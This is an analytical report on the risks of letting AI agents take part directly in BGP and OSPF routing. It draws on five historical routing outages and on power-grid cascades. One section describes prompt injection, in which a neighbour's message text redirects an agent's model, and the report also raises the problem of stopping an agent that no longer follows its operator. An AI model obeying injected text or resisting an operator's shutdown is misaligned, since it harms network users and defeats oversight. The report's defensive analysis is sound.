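Conventional routers can run for months without a restart, but an agent has more reasons to stop. The model provider may retire the model version or have an outage, or the operator may change the prompt. If each of these closes the agent's session with its neighbours, they have to reroute each time.

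An agent is hardest to remove in an emergency. An operator who suspects that it is announcing bad routes will want to stop it at once, but cutting the session also removes its good routes, and customers with no other path lose their connection. A more orderly shutdown moves traffic elsewhere first, by raising routing metrics or withdrawing routes one at a time, and then closes the session. That takes time and works only if the agent still follows the operator's instructions.

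### Taking a message back

With a conditional commit, the router itself runs the timer that undoes a bad change, so the timer works even if the change has cut off the engineer who made it. But an agent that speaks the protocol as a member has to undo its message by sending another one.

OSPF makes a router wait 5 seconds before it replaces its own description. In BGP, Rekhter suggests at least 30 seconds between advertisements to a neighbour in another network, and 5 seconds within the same network. A link can overload in much less time than any of these waits.

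The correction also has to reach the other routers. OSPF is fairly robust here, because routers pass descriptions from neighbour to neighbour over the links themselves and don't depend on the paths they have just computed. Moy also recommends giving these descriptions priority over ordinary traffic. BGP is more exposed, because two speakers inside one network often connect through several other routers, along paths that OSPF has computed.

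The agent's own connection may be the weakest point. Many agents use a model that runs in a cloud provider's data centre. If the agent reaches that model through the network it helps to control, one wrong announcement can cut it off. The agent then couldn't work out a correction, but its protocol speaker would keep advertising the mistake. The mistake could persist because BGP routes don't expire while the session lasts, and an OSPF link-state advertisement expires after an hour only if the speaker stops refreshing it.

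A separate management network would let the operator step in, but Eckert and Clemm observe that many networks, such as those in factories, don't have one, often because of the cost. They describe a cheaper alternative that the IETF has already standardised, the Autonomic Control Plane. This small, fixed routing system carries management traffic over the same cables but works before anyone has configured the ordinary routing. An operator could use it to reach B after a bad message. It still shares some basic networking software with the rest of the router, so a fault in that software could disable both.

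### Instructions hidden in messages

A BGP update consists almost entirely of numbers, and a conventional speaker uses each one for a fixed purpose. A malicious neighbour can send it a false route but can't give it a different task. A language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text, so a sentence in the data written to look like an instruction may change what the model does next. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

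This is why NCFED has a rule on untrusted content, but no current model is completely reliable at following such a rule. The rule also covers only what agents send each other over NCFED, not the fields of BGP or OSPF messages.

A member's exposure to attack therefore depends on how much text it reads. An attacker has little room to manipulate an agent that receives only address blocks and routing costs. But in the emulated networks of Pereira, Sherry and Thaker, the agents rejected a hijacked route partly because they read registry entries and asked Amazon's agent about those entries in ordinary language. A dishonest neighbour could use the same channel to send text directly to the model.

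Agents on the management plane have this problem too, since they read logs and support tickets, but a reviewer still sees the change they propose and may notice that it has nothing to do with the fault. A control-plane member's change takes effect as soon as the model acts. The damage can also go beyond routing if the agent has other tools, such as logins to other routers. An operator can restrict the model to fixed-format fields and a few tools, but then it loses much of the context that made it better than a conventional program at spotting the hijack.

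### Finding out what happened

After a bad configuration change, an investigator can usually find the ticket, who approved the change, exactly what changed and when it was committed. A routing message records much less. An OSPF link-state advertisement identifies the router that issued it, and a BGP route lists the networks it has crossed, but neither has a field for the agent's model version, prompt or reasons.

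The evidence in the network doesn't last, either. Each new description a router floods replaces the old one in every database, so once the agent corrects its mistake, the faulty description survives only if some other system recorded it.

Operators can keep their own logs of what a model received and sent, as Capobianco and colleagues recommend for requests between agents, and these logs would answer many questions. But an investigator can't reliably confirm the cause by running the model again on the same input, because it may give a different answer. And if one agent acted on a message from another company's agent, each company holds only part of the record and may not want to share it.

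### What if a conventional speaker keeps the session alive?

Designers can avoid some of these problems by leaving the speaker's routine work to ordinary code. In NetClaw, such code keeps the BGP session running while the model decides what to announce. Du and Chan recommend a similar division for control systems in general, in which a fast conventional controller runs all the time and the language model occasionally adjusts its targets and limits. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps the last values.

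This meets the deadlines in the table, since sending a keepalive requires no judgement. The operator can restart or replace the model without the neighbours detecting it. The speaker also computes paths the same way as the other routers, so packets don't loop between A and B. There is little reason to admit an agent any other way.

One drawback is that keepalives now show only that the speaker works. NCFED does this by design, and Capobianco and colleagues specify that heartbeats must never reach the application layer, where the agent runs. A model could be offline for hours while its speaker keeps advertising its last decision. That's often harmless, because yesterday's link cost is usually still right today, but it's a problem if the decision was meant to be temporary, such as a detour during a repair. The speaker would then need its own time limit and a safe setting to return to.

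The other differences remain even if a conventional program formats the message. When the model chooses the cost of B's link, the other routers act on that cost just as quickly. Nobody has approved it, text from outside may have influenced it, and the speaker has to send a second message to undo it.

Du and Chan argue mathematically that this may be acceptable. They assume that if the model's setting is wrong by δ, the controller's output is wrong by at most L × δ, where L is a constant. Under this assumption, small mistakes by the model cause only small disturbances, which a stable controller can absorb. They call this a design template, not a theorem, and consider the lack of stability proofs the main open problem in the field.

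The assumption doesn't hold for link costs. A's path to D through B costs 1 plus the cost of B's link, and its path through C costs 4. If B's link costs 2, A sends all its traffic through B. If it costs 3, the two paths tie and OSPF splits the traffic evenly. If it costs 4, all the traffic goes through C. An error of one unit can therefore move half of A's traffic, while raising the cost from 10 to 1,000 would change nothing.

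Eckert and Clemm propose keeping language models out of live decisions. The models would write the control software and test it in simulated networks, and routers would then run the finished program. This fits Du and Chan's finding that the strongest guarantees survive when engineers verify a model's work before anyone uses it. The approach restores a check before decisions take effect, and the running system has no language model that could take instructions from a neighbour's message. But the finished program can't read an unfamiliar contract or investigate why a small hosting company suddenly claims to carry Amazon's traffic, which are the abilities that make a language model attractive as a member.

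### What if a bad command does just as much harm?

Errors made through management access can also reach other routers. If an engineer approves the wrong cost for B's link, the other routers receive the same description that a member agent would have sent. Management access can do more damage than membership, because it lets someone erase a router's configuration or change hundreds of devices at once, while a member can send only what the protocol allows.

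Membership lets more actions take effect without review, but it doesn't make the worst single action any worse. Suppose an agent makes 200 decisions a day and one in a thousand is harmful. As a member, it causes a harmful change about every 5 days. If it has to submit proposals instead, and reviewers catch 80% of the bad ones, a harmful change gets through about every 25 days. These numbers are illustrative and assume that reviewers read the 200th proposal of the day as carefully as the first. If reviewers start approving proposals out of habit, most of the benefit of review disappears.

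The objection is strongest when an agent is already allowed to change configurations without approval. Its decisions reach the other routers almost as directly as a member's, so an operator should be about as careful with it. It still has two advantages over a member. The router can restore its old setting on its own, and the operator can switch the agent off without closing a session.

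## How have single members brought down routing networks?

Some of the largest failures of routing networks began with one machine, one small company or one deleted filter. Engineers or outside investigators have published enough detail about five of these failures for readers to follow them step by step. The five cases show how other members respond to a bad message, but none involved a language model, so they can't be used to estimate how often an AI agent would send one.

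### The ARPANET, 1980: an update that never became old

On 27 October 1980, the ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, was unusable for several hours, with almost none of its nodes able to communicate reliably. *Vulnerabilities of network control protocols* (Rosen, 1981) traced the failure to three copies of one routing message.

The network's routers, called IMPs (Interface Message Processors), flooded descriptions of their links much as OSPF routers do now. Each IMP issued a description one to twelve times a minute, and each description normally reached the whole network in about a tenth of a second. Each description had a sequence number from 0 to 63 so that other IMPs could tell new ones from old ones. After 63, the numbers started again at 0.

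With numbers that go round in a circle, "newer" can't just mean "higher". An IMP in effect counted forward from the number it had to the number that had just arrived, and accepted the arrival as newer if this took fewer than 32 steps. If it took exactly 32, the higher number won. The rule works as long as only a few consecutive numbers are in circulation. On that day, descriptions from IMP 50 were circulating with the numbers 8, 40 and 44:

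- 40 replaced 8, because it was exactly 32 steps ahead and higher.
- 44 replaced 40, because it was 4 steps ahead.
- 8 replaced 44, because counting from 44 through 63 and 0 to 8 takes 28 steps.

Each time an IMP replaced one description with another, it sent the "new" one to all its neighbours, so the three descriptions kept circulating through the network. This left the IMPs little processor time or memory for anything else, including the short messages that tested their lines, so they declared working lines dead.

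The three descriptions were identical except for their numbers, which differ by one binary digit at a time (001000, 101000, 101100). Rosen attributes this to a faulty IMP that twice changed a 1 to a 0, starting from number 44 (101100). Each message had a checksum, a value that reveals changed digits. But when an IMP resent a description, it rebuilt the message from a table in its memory. The software didn't check that table on every use, so the corrupted numbers went out in messages that passed the check.

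Rosen's colleagues at Bolt Beranek and Newman, the company that ran the network, restarted the IMPs in their own building. These worked until someone reconnected them and their neighbours sent them the same three descriptions. Within an hour the engineers had a patch that made every IMP ignore updates from IMP 50. Distributing it took several hours instead of the usual minutes, because most IMPs had no staff on site and the control centre could only control them through the ARPANET.

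IMP 50 was off the network for the whole outage. Disconnecting a faulty agent stops it from sending more messages, but those it has already sent may continue to circulate. OSPF has since prevented this particular failure by using a much longer number that doesn't wrap around. The designers had also limited how often an IMP could issue a description, but not how often the others could forward it. A rate limit on an agent likewise doesn't limit how often other members forward its messages. The case doesn't show whether a model would choose good routes, since the routes that the IMPs calculated were correct throughout.

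### An optimiser's routes reach Verizon

Unlike the ARPANET, the internet has no single operator. According to *Analysis of a route leak* (2025), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, any network with neighbours to connect to can join the internet's routing without permission or proof of competence.

In June 2019 the Pennsylvania internet provider DQE Communications was using Noction's BGP optimiser, a tool that steers a network's traffic by creating routes. Cloudflare's *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet Offline Today* describes how the optimiser split a /20 block belonging to Cloudflare, which delivers websites for other businesses, into two /21 blocks. Routers choose the longest matching prefix, so inside DQE's network the two new routes overrode the original, and DQE could send each half a different way.

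Cloudflare had never announced many of these smaller blocks. The optimiser had generated the routes itself and listed Cloudflare as the network at the end of the path. The routes were harmless while they stayed inside DQE, but DQE also announced them to a customer, the metals manufacturer Allegheny Technologies. Allegheny passed them to its other provider, Verizon, and Verizon passed them to the rest of the internet. Routers in the networks that accepted them preferred them to Cloudflare's own routes, for the same reason DQE's had. Those routers sent traffic for Cloudflare, Amazon and many others towards Pennsylvania, through networks without the capacity to carry it.

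Levy (2019), in *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts*, timed the leak from archived routing data. The first leaked Cloudflare route appeared at 10:34:25 UTC on 24 June and the last disappeared at 12:38:54. At least 101 routes to Cloudflare leaked, and Levy cites a count of about 2,400 affected networks. At the worst point, Cloudflare lost about 15% of its global traffic.

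Cloudflare's engineers couldn't undo the leak themselves because the routes came from another network. They phoned and emailed DQE and Verizon, where it was early morning. They eventually reached someone at DQE who could stop the announcements, and the routes went back to normal. Verizon still hadn't replied more than eight hours after the incident.

The DQE incident is the closest precedent for an AI member, because a program was originating routes that no person had written. The optimiser seems to have worked as its makers intended, but as DQE had set it up, it had no way to keep those routes inside the network. BGP has a standard tag, NO_EXPORT, that tells routers not to announce a route outside the network, and Levy thinks it would have helped immensely. An AI agent that adjusted routes inside one company would need the same kind of boundary, and it would be unwise to rely on the agent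 to add the tag each time.

Some engineers object to the whole practice. In a thread on the NANOG mailing list, *CloudFlare issues?* (Paine, 2019), Pavel Lunin saw no difference between hijacking an address block and optimising with fake announcements on another network's behalf. The comparison is harsh on DQE, which did not intend to attract anyone's traffic, but a router in London that received one of the /21 routes would have sent traffic for those addresses to Pennsylvania whether the announcement was deliberate or not.

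Other companies' filters determined how far the routes spread. Telia, NTT and AT&T reject a route from one of the internet's largest networks if another of the largest networks appears further along the path. Those networks all connect to each other directly, so such a path is a sign of a leak. The three companies' networks don't appear among those that accepted the routes from Verizon. Filtering has improved since. In May 2025 one network leaked about 4,600 routes for about three hours, and APNIC reports that many parts of the internet were unaffected because networks there discard routes that contradict the signed RPKI records. But Verizon was missing filters in 2019, and most of the companies that lost traffic had no say in how Verizon or DQE ran their routers. Most companies that lost traffic because of an AI agent's mistakes would likewise have no say in how the agent was run.

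### Facebook's name servers withdraw themselves

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet for more than five hours. According to Facebook (2021), a command issued during routine maintenance took down every connection in the company's backbone, its private network between data centres. The command was meant to measure the backbone's spare capacity. Facebook had a program that audited such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

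This began as a management-plane error, and the control plane then made it worse. Facebook's name servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into addresses, were in smaller facilities that connect the backbone to the rest of the internet. They announced their own addresses over BGP, and each was set to withdraw its routes if it couldn't reach the data centres.

This rule works well when one facility loses its connection, because users then reach a name server somewhere else. When the whole backbone went down, the test failed at every facility and all the name servers withdrew, so nobody could reach them even though they were still running.

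Martinho and Strickx's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* describes the failure as seen from outside Facebook. A burst of routing changes came from Facebook at about 15:40 UTC, and by around 15:50 Cloudflare's public lookup service could no longer find facebook.com. The name came back at 21:20. During the outage, apps retried and people reloaded pages, so lookup services around the world received 30 times their usual number of queries. Some of Facebook's other addresses stayed reachable throughout, but they were of little use because the names could not be looked up.

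Problems with access and tools slowed the repair more than BGP did. Facebook's engineers had lost both their normal connection to the data centres and the separate "out-of-band" one for emergencies, and many of their diagnostic tools needed the name servers. The company sent people to the data centres, but security made the buildings hard to enter, and the routers were hard to modify even in person.

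After restoring the backbone, the engineers couldn't switch everything on at once. Individual data centres had reported drops in power use of tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of that demand could have damaged electrical systems or overloaded the caches. Facebook credits the smooth restart to its regular drills, which had covered the loss of an entire region but never the loss of the backbone.

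Unlike the optimiser, each name server acted on an accurate measurement and withdrew as its designers intended in that situation, but the rule didn't account for the other facilities. A more capable program in the same place, with the same information, would have had no obvious reason to act differently. The case is weaker evidence about one member acting alone, because the failure needed an outside command to start it and many members to complete it.

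### Rogers: one deleted filter

Canada's most serious case began in July 2022, when the telecoms company Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade of its core network, which carried both its mobile and its fixed-line traffic. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which Canada's telecoms regulator commissioned, describes how staff who wanted to tidy up the configuration files deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which connect the core to the rest of the network.

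The filter limited which routes those routers copied from BGP into OSPF. Without it, they copied the internet's full routing table into OSPF and flooded it to the core routers. OSPF can't handle nearly that many routes. The core routers ran out of memory and processor time, then crashed.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 4:43 | Staff delete the filter on the first router |
| 4:45 | Core equipment begins to fail |
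| 4:58 | Core routers can't process traffic, and services stop |
| 6:00 | Rogers' technology chief warns two competitors of possible cyberattacks |
| About 7:00 | Staff reach the network operations centre |
| 8:54 | First message to customers, on Twitter |
| About 19:00 | Engineers identify the cause |
| 9 July, 7:00 | Outage ends after gradual restoration |

More than 12 million Rogers customers lost service. Many people couldn't call 911 because their phones still detected the company's radio signal and so didn't switch to another network.

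The core routers had no limit on how many routes they would accept, and Xona thinks such a limit would have prevented the failure. Limits can also cause failures, as they did at the Australian operator Optus in 2023. The routers behaved as configured, and the routes they flooded were real. The case is relevant to AI agents because of how the change got past Rogers' own review.

Rogers initially rated the upgrade as high risk. Its risk algorithm counted earlier successes, so the rating fell to medium as phases went well, and to low by the sixth phase. Low-risk changes needed no lab test or approval from higher up. But the earlier phases had involved different changes, so their success was poor evidence about what would happen when someone deleted a filter between BGP and OSPF. Operators will be tempted to judge AI agents in the same way. A year of adjusting link costs without trouble shows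 that an agent can do that task, but it is much weaker evidence of how the agent will perform the first time it changes what one protocol passes to another.

For the first hours, Rogers' engineers concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, instead of the distribution routers that were overloading them. They had made several changes that night and couldn't tell which one to reverse. They also couldn't read the core routers' error logs, because the management network ran over the core. Staff phones used Rogers' network too, so the company had to send out SIM cards from other operators before people at remote sites could talk to the crisis team.

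Rogers has since added limits on the core and distribution routers and built a separate management network. In a July 2026 letter listed on the regulator's page about the outage, the CRTC's *General Information*, Rogers writes that it has fully implemented all of Xona's recommendations.

### A malformed attribute

In the fifth case, the faulty message affected only some brands of router. A BGP update describes a route in fields called attributes, and engineers have added new kinds over the years. A router that doesn't recognise an attribute can often pass it on unchanged, so that new features work across networks with older equipment. A broken attribute can therefore cross many routers before it reaches one that tries to read it.

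At about 7:00 UTC on 20 May 2025, a route to an ordinary block began to spread with an attribute called Prefix-SID, which is meant for use inside a single network. Its contents were all zeros, which made it invalid. The network analyst benjojo (2025), in *BGP handling bug causes widespread internet routing instability*, looked through the archive of bgp.tools, a service that records BGP messages from thousands of sessions, and found that the result depended on the software:

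- Most routers, including those running Cisco's IOS-XR and Nokia's software, filtered the message out if their operators had turned on tolerance for errors.
- Juniper's routers stayed up and forwarded it.
- Arista's routers closed the session it had arrived on.

Many large carriers use Juniper and many of their customers use Arista, so the message passed through the carriers and cut off the customers. Closing the session was the standard response for a long time. The equipment maker Extreme Networks notes that the original BGP rules require it and that a later standard offers less disruptive options. But the response is disproportionate, because one bad route makes the router lose all the good routes from that neighbour.

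An operator who wrote to NANOG that day had lost 11 of 12 IPv4 connections to upstream providers in Virginia, with errors in the logs from 07:01:51 to 07:08:08. benjojo counted around 100 networks with problems and estimated that the worst affected lost internet access for up to 10 minutes. The archive received well over 150,000 messages per second during the incident, compared with 20,000 to 30,000 normally.

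Nobody knows for certain who sent the attribute. The owner of the address block probably didn't, because some copies of the same routes lack it. benjojo suspects one of two carriers along the way, Starcloud or Hutchison, and thinks someone may have configured a session with an outside network as if it were internal. Hutchison connects to many internet exchange points. The servers that distribute routes there run Bird, a program that doesn't support the attribute and so passed it along.

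An operator who turns on error tolerance protects their own network, but not necessarily anyone else's. In NANOG's *BGP malformed update/attribute list* (2025), a contributor whose Juniper routers had kept their sessions up warned that networks further downstream might still be affected.

The incident is another reason for an AI agent to let an established speaker write its messages. That speaker could still send a malformed attribute, because the carrier in this incident was presumably using ordinary commercial equipment.

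### Repair through the failed network

Four of the five failures spread through well-formed messages from legitimate members. The fifth message was malformed, but many routers forwarded it anyway. No person approved any of these messages before other members acted on them, so the failures spread much faster than they could be repaired. The ARPANET's updates crossed the network in a tenth of a second but took hours to remove. Rogers lost its core network in 15 minutes and needed 26 hours to recover.

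The ARPANET's control centre, Facebook's engineers and Rogers' engineers were slow to repair their networks because they needed those same networks to do the work. In 2019 Cloudflare's phones and email worked, but it took time to find someone at DQE who could act. In the logs that operators shared, the 2025 disruption passed within minutes, and routers normally re-establish a dropped BGP session automatically.

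A separate way to reach network equipment helps during an outage only if it doesn't fail with the network. Bolt Beranek and Newman's engineers could dial in to some ARPANET nodes over ordinary telephone lines and examine the memory of the nodes in their own building. This didn't let them control the rest of the network, but it's a large part of why they understood the problem within an hour. Rogers' engineers had neither logs nor phones and needed about 14 hours. Facebook's out-of-band network failed along with its main one, and the company's account doesn't explain why.

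An AI agent that does repairs would usually need a working name service and a connection to its model, and at Facebook the name service had failed too. The repairs at Facebook and Rogers also required people who could physically reach a router, and the 2019 repair required a phone call to a stranger at another company. An operator could hand most of its daily routing work to an agent and still need staff who know the network well enough to make such repairs at short notice.

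### Could a reasoning agent have prevented any of them?

The 2019 leak is the incident that an AI agent would most likely have stopped. A metals manufacturer suddenly offered Verizon routes to Cloudflare, Amazon and many other networks, which makes no commercial sense. Most of the models that Pereira, Sherry and Thaker tested rejected a hijacked route partly for this kind of reason, and an agent at Verizon might have done the same. But Verizon didn't need an agent. Cloudflare lists several conventional measures that would have stopped the leak, including a cap on the number of routes that Verizon accepted from Allegheny. A cap works immediately, costs almost nothing and doesn't require a model to read every route.

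A model would have been most useful at Rogers before the change, when it could have reviewed the proposal. It could have looked up what the filter did, noticed that without the filter the routers would copy the full internet table into OSPF, and objected to the low risk rating. The success of the earlier phases wouldn't have distracted it unless someone gave it that record and told it to take it into account. Models read configuration files well enough for this to be plausible. A lab test might also have found the problem, and Xona Partners consider one normal practice for such a change. An agent might equally have caused the outage, since engineers like to delegate chores such as tidying up configuration files.

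Facebook's case is harder to judge. The smaller facilities had lost the backbone but still had their internet connections, so an agent at one of them could have checked whether the other name servers' routes were disappearing too. If they were, it might have concluded that withdrawing its own routes would help nobody, and kept announcing them. Facebook's services would still have been down because the data centres were unreachable, but names would have kept resolving and some internal tools might have worked. A conventional rule that always kept a few facilities announced could have achieved the same. An agent free to ignore health checks would also sometimes ignore a correct one.

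A language model's reasoning would not have affected the spread of the ARPANET's updates or the malformed attribute. Both failures happened in routine message handling, which is far faster than a model can respond and too low-level for anyone to consult one. A model might have sped up the diagnosis, for example by noticing that 8, 40 and 44 each differ from the next by one binary digit, but the ARPANET's engineers diagnosed the fault fairly quickly without one.

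This analysis benefits from hindsight. The claim that an agent would have spotted the one change that caused an outage leaves out the harmless changes it would also have blocked. Even on a generous reading, the agents at Verizon and Rogers would have been checking what others proposed to do, and neither would have needed the ability to announce a route.

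## How do power grids fail when automatic participants react wrongly?

The routing failures spread through messages that other members accepted. On a power grid, a failure can spread without messages, because generators, solar panels and data centres measure the voltage and frequency at their own terminals. When one of them disconnects, the others' readings change, and they may disconnect too. The devices in the cases below were relays, inverters and backup systems with fixed rules, not AI agents.

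### Lost lines and lost generators

Electric current spreads over all the lines between two places at once, so when one line drops out, its share moves to the others almost instantly. Suppose three identical lines bring 900 megawatts into a city, 300 on each, and each can safely carry 400. If one fails, the other two carry 450 each, so they heat up, expand and sag. If one of them touches a tree, a protective relay (a device that detects short circuits) disconnects it, and the last line is left with 900 megawatts, which it can't carry for long. Operators normally prevent this by limiting the total to 800 megawatts, so that any two lines can carry it if the third fails.

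Losing a generator changes the frequency of the whole interconnected grid. The initial rate of change is f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S), where f₀ is the nominal frequency, ΔP is the surplus or shortfall of power, S is the capacity of the spinning machines, and H is how many seconds their stored energy could supply power at that capacity. The 2 is there because this energy is proportional to the square of the machines' speed, so slowing them by 1% releases about 2% of it.

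If a 50-hertz grid with 40 gigawatts of rated capacity and an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds loses 2 gigawatts of generation, its frequency starts to fall at 50 × 2 / (2 × 4 × 40), or about 0.31 hertz per second. At that rate it would reach 49 hertz, where European grids start to cut off customers automatically, in a little over 3 seconds. Governors and batteries normally slow the fall before then. But if the disturbance causes other generators to disconnect, the shortfall (ΔP) grows and the frequency falls faster.

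Automatic devices can make either kind of cascade worse. A device may measure the grid wrongly, or measure it correctly but follow a rule that doesn't suit the situation. A reaction that is harmless in one device can be dangerous when thousands of devices react the same way at once.

### The 2003 blackout in North America

Shortly after 4 p.m. on 14 August 2003, power failed across parts of eight US states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimated that 50 million people lived in the affected area, which had 61,800 megawatts of load. Parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

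The trouble began in Ohio, at the utility FirstEnergy. The program that alerted its operators to events on the grid had stopped working earlier that afternoon, and their screens did not show that it had failed. The task force concluded that the software failure "may have contributed significantly" to the outage, IT World Canada reported. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) attributes the failure to a bug in an energy management system of about four million lines of code.

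Over the next hour or so, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The operators received phone calls about problems on the grid, but without alarms they didn't recognise how serious the situation was.

At about 4:06 p.m. a relay disconnected another major line, Sammis–Star, although the line hadn't touched anything. Relays of this type divide the voltage by the current, because a low result usually means a short circuit. Here the result was low because the line was overloaded and the voltage had sagged. The relay measured correctly, but its rule couldn't distinguish an overload from a short circuit. As the overload moved to other lines, relays disconnected them for the same reason, and the cascade was over in about seven minutes.

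NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) looks for the causes in events before the Sammis–Star line was lost. It rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and holds people and organisations responsible for their decisions and failures to act. According to The Register, the official final report likewise put most of the blame on FirstEnergy, for poor communications, inadequate training and untrimmed trees. That seems a fair judgement of responsibility. The operators had more than an hour to act, but they didn't know they needed to.

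### Solar inverters in California

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut Fire broke out in the Cajon Pass in Southern California, near three 500-kilovolt and two 287-kilovolt lines. The fire caused short circuits on the lines, and relays cleared them as intended. The grid still lost about 1,200 megawatts of solar generation, as Troutman Energy Report's *NERC Recommends Inverter Changes* (2017) describes. The solar plants had not burned, but their inverters, which turn the panels' direct current into alternating current, had stopped feeding the grid.

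The inverters stopped for two reasons, according to ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW*. Some reacted to a false frequency reading that they had calculated almost instantly. Others were set to stop whenever the voltage was more than 10% above or below normal.

A frequency reading based on a single wave can easily be false. A simple way to calculate frequency is to time the interval between the moments when the voltage crosses zero, which is 8.33 milliseconds at 60 hertz. A short circuit can suddenly shift the wave. If that delays one crossing by half a millisecond, the interval becomes 8.83 milliseconds and the calculated frequency drops to 56.6 hertz. The machines on the grid can't slow down that much in a hundredth of a second, and the actual frequency during the fire hardly changed.

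An inverter that waited for a few more waves would have detected the error. Reacting at once is a sensible way to protect an inverter, but many inverters reacted this way to the same short circuit. The Washington Examiner's *Grid watchdog raises alarm over solar panel problems* reported that NERC found inverters "susceptible to erroneous tripping" and that manufacturers recommended changes.

The changes didn't end the wider problem of plants dropping out after routine faults. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* covers four such disturbances between March and June 2024. In the March disturbance, the grid lost 28 solar and wind units with a combined output of 1,046 megawatts. In all four cases, the protection equipment had cleared the original fault correctly.

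### Germany's 50.2-hertz rule

Germany's solar inverters could have caused an even larger loss even if every measurement had been correct. From the mid-2000s, the rules for connecting small solar systems to local networks required them to switch off immediately if the frequency rose above 50.2 hertz. High frequency means the grid has too much power, so removing some generation helps. The rule did no harm while few people had solar panels.

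By about 2011, hundreds of thousands of households, farms and businesses had installed solar panels with inverters that disconnected when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. If that had happened on a sunny day, the grid could have lost far more generation than the 3 gigawatts of fast reserve that continental Europe's operators held for a sudden loss. The surplus of power that had raised the frequency would have turned into a severe shortage, and once the frequency recovered, the inverters could have reconnected and caused another surplus.

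The solution was to make inverters reduce their output gradually instead of switching off at a threshold. Newer inverters reduce it by 40% for each hertz above 50.2. Suppose the panels are producing 10 gigawatts when the frequency reaches 50.21 hertz. The old rule would switch off all 10 gigawatts, while the new one cuts output by 0.4%, or 40 megawatts, and cuts more only if the frequency keeps rising.

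The new rule didn't change the inverters already on people's roofs. A 2012 ordinance started a retrofit of roughly 300,000 larger systems, which took several years. Technicians gave some inverters the slope and set others to different thresholds so they wouldn't all switch off together. The feared blackout never happened. Engineers could identify the danger in advance because the threshold was in a published rule, and they could count the systems that followed it.

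### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years. It was also the first that started with too much voltage.

Grid operators control voltage mostly through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. A long high-voltage line supplies more reactive power than it absorbs when it's lightly loaded, so the voltage tends to rise when less power flows.

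The voltage in Spain had been varying noticeably since 10:30. In the half hour before the blackout, power flows and voltages oscillated in two separate episodes. The French and Spanish operators damped the oscillations with agreed measures, which worked, but also reduced the load on the lines and so raised the voltage. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), which presents the findings of a 49-member panel, the rest took less than half a minute:

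- **12:32:57:** A generator's transformer in the Granada area disconnects, and the grid loses 355 megawatts of generation along with the reactive power it was absorbing. The voltage rises.
- **12:33:16:** Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz.
- **12:33:17:** A further 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces.
- **12:33:19:** The frequency is falling, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe.
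- **12:33:21:** The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect.

Each generator that disconnected because of high voltage stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the others. The margin between permitted voltages and disconnection thresholds was already small. According to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, compared with 420 in Portugal, while generators were allowed to disconnect at 435 or 440. Many generators also had protection settings that differed from the requirements or didn't suit the system.

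Spain's wind and solar plants mostly ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output. Suppose a solar farm produces 100 megawatts and absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If it halves its output, it absorbs only 10 units, regardless of the voltage. The lines also carry less power, so the voltage rises just as the farm does less to hold it down. The panel found that plants with no limit on how fast they changed output sometimes changed the voltage about as abruptly as switching equipment does.

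Conventional plants were supposed to adjust to the voltage, but some fell short. The rules didn't specify how quickly plants had to respond, and those that failed to comply faced no financial consequence. The operators also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand. Staff had disconnected some while the voltage was low during the oscillations, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected. According to pv magazine, the operators also had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied.

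The last line of defence was automatic load shedding, which responds to falling frequency by disconnecting customers so that demand matches the remaining generation. It activated in both Spain and Portugal but couldn't stop the collapse, because the problem was high voltage. Disconnecting customers also leaves lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage further. Power was fully back in Portugal after about 12 hours and in Spain after almost 16.

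The panel names no single root cause, and its account doesn't support simply blaming either renewable or conventional plants. Many of the devices operated as their owners had set them.

### Data centres in Virginia

Large consumers can also disconnect together. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States. Relays disconnected the line, then automatically reconnected it in case the fault had cleared. Reconnecting usually works because most faults, such as those caused by lightning, are brief. But the arrester was permanently damaged, so each reconnection caused another short circuit. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports six faults in 82 seconds, each lasting between 42 and 66 milliseconds.

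During each fault, the voltage nearby dropped to between 25% and 40% of normal. Data centres protect their computers from such dips with batteries or flywheels that take over instantly. Battery systems usually return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But many data centres also count the dips, and after three within a minute they switch to backup power and stay there until someone reconnects them by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, a set of NERC slides, calls this "3 strikes you're out".

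When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected at once and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all from data centres. The drop in demand raised the frequency to 60.047 hertz, and it took about 4 minutes to settle. The voltage peaked at 7% above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting it.

The counting rule treats three dips as evidence that the grid is in trouble, but these three came from one broken part and a relay that kept testing it. The counting rule and the relay's retesting rule were both reasonable, and NERC attributes most of the loss to the way they interacted.

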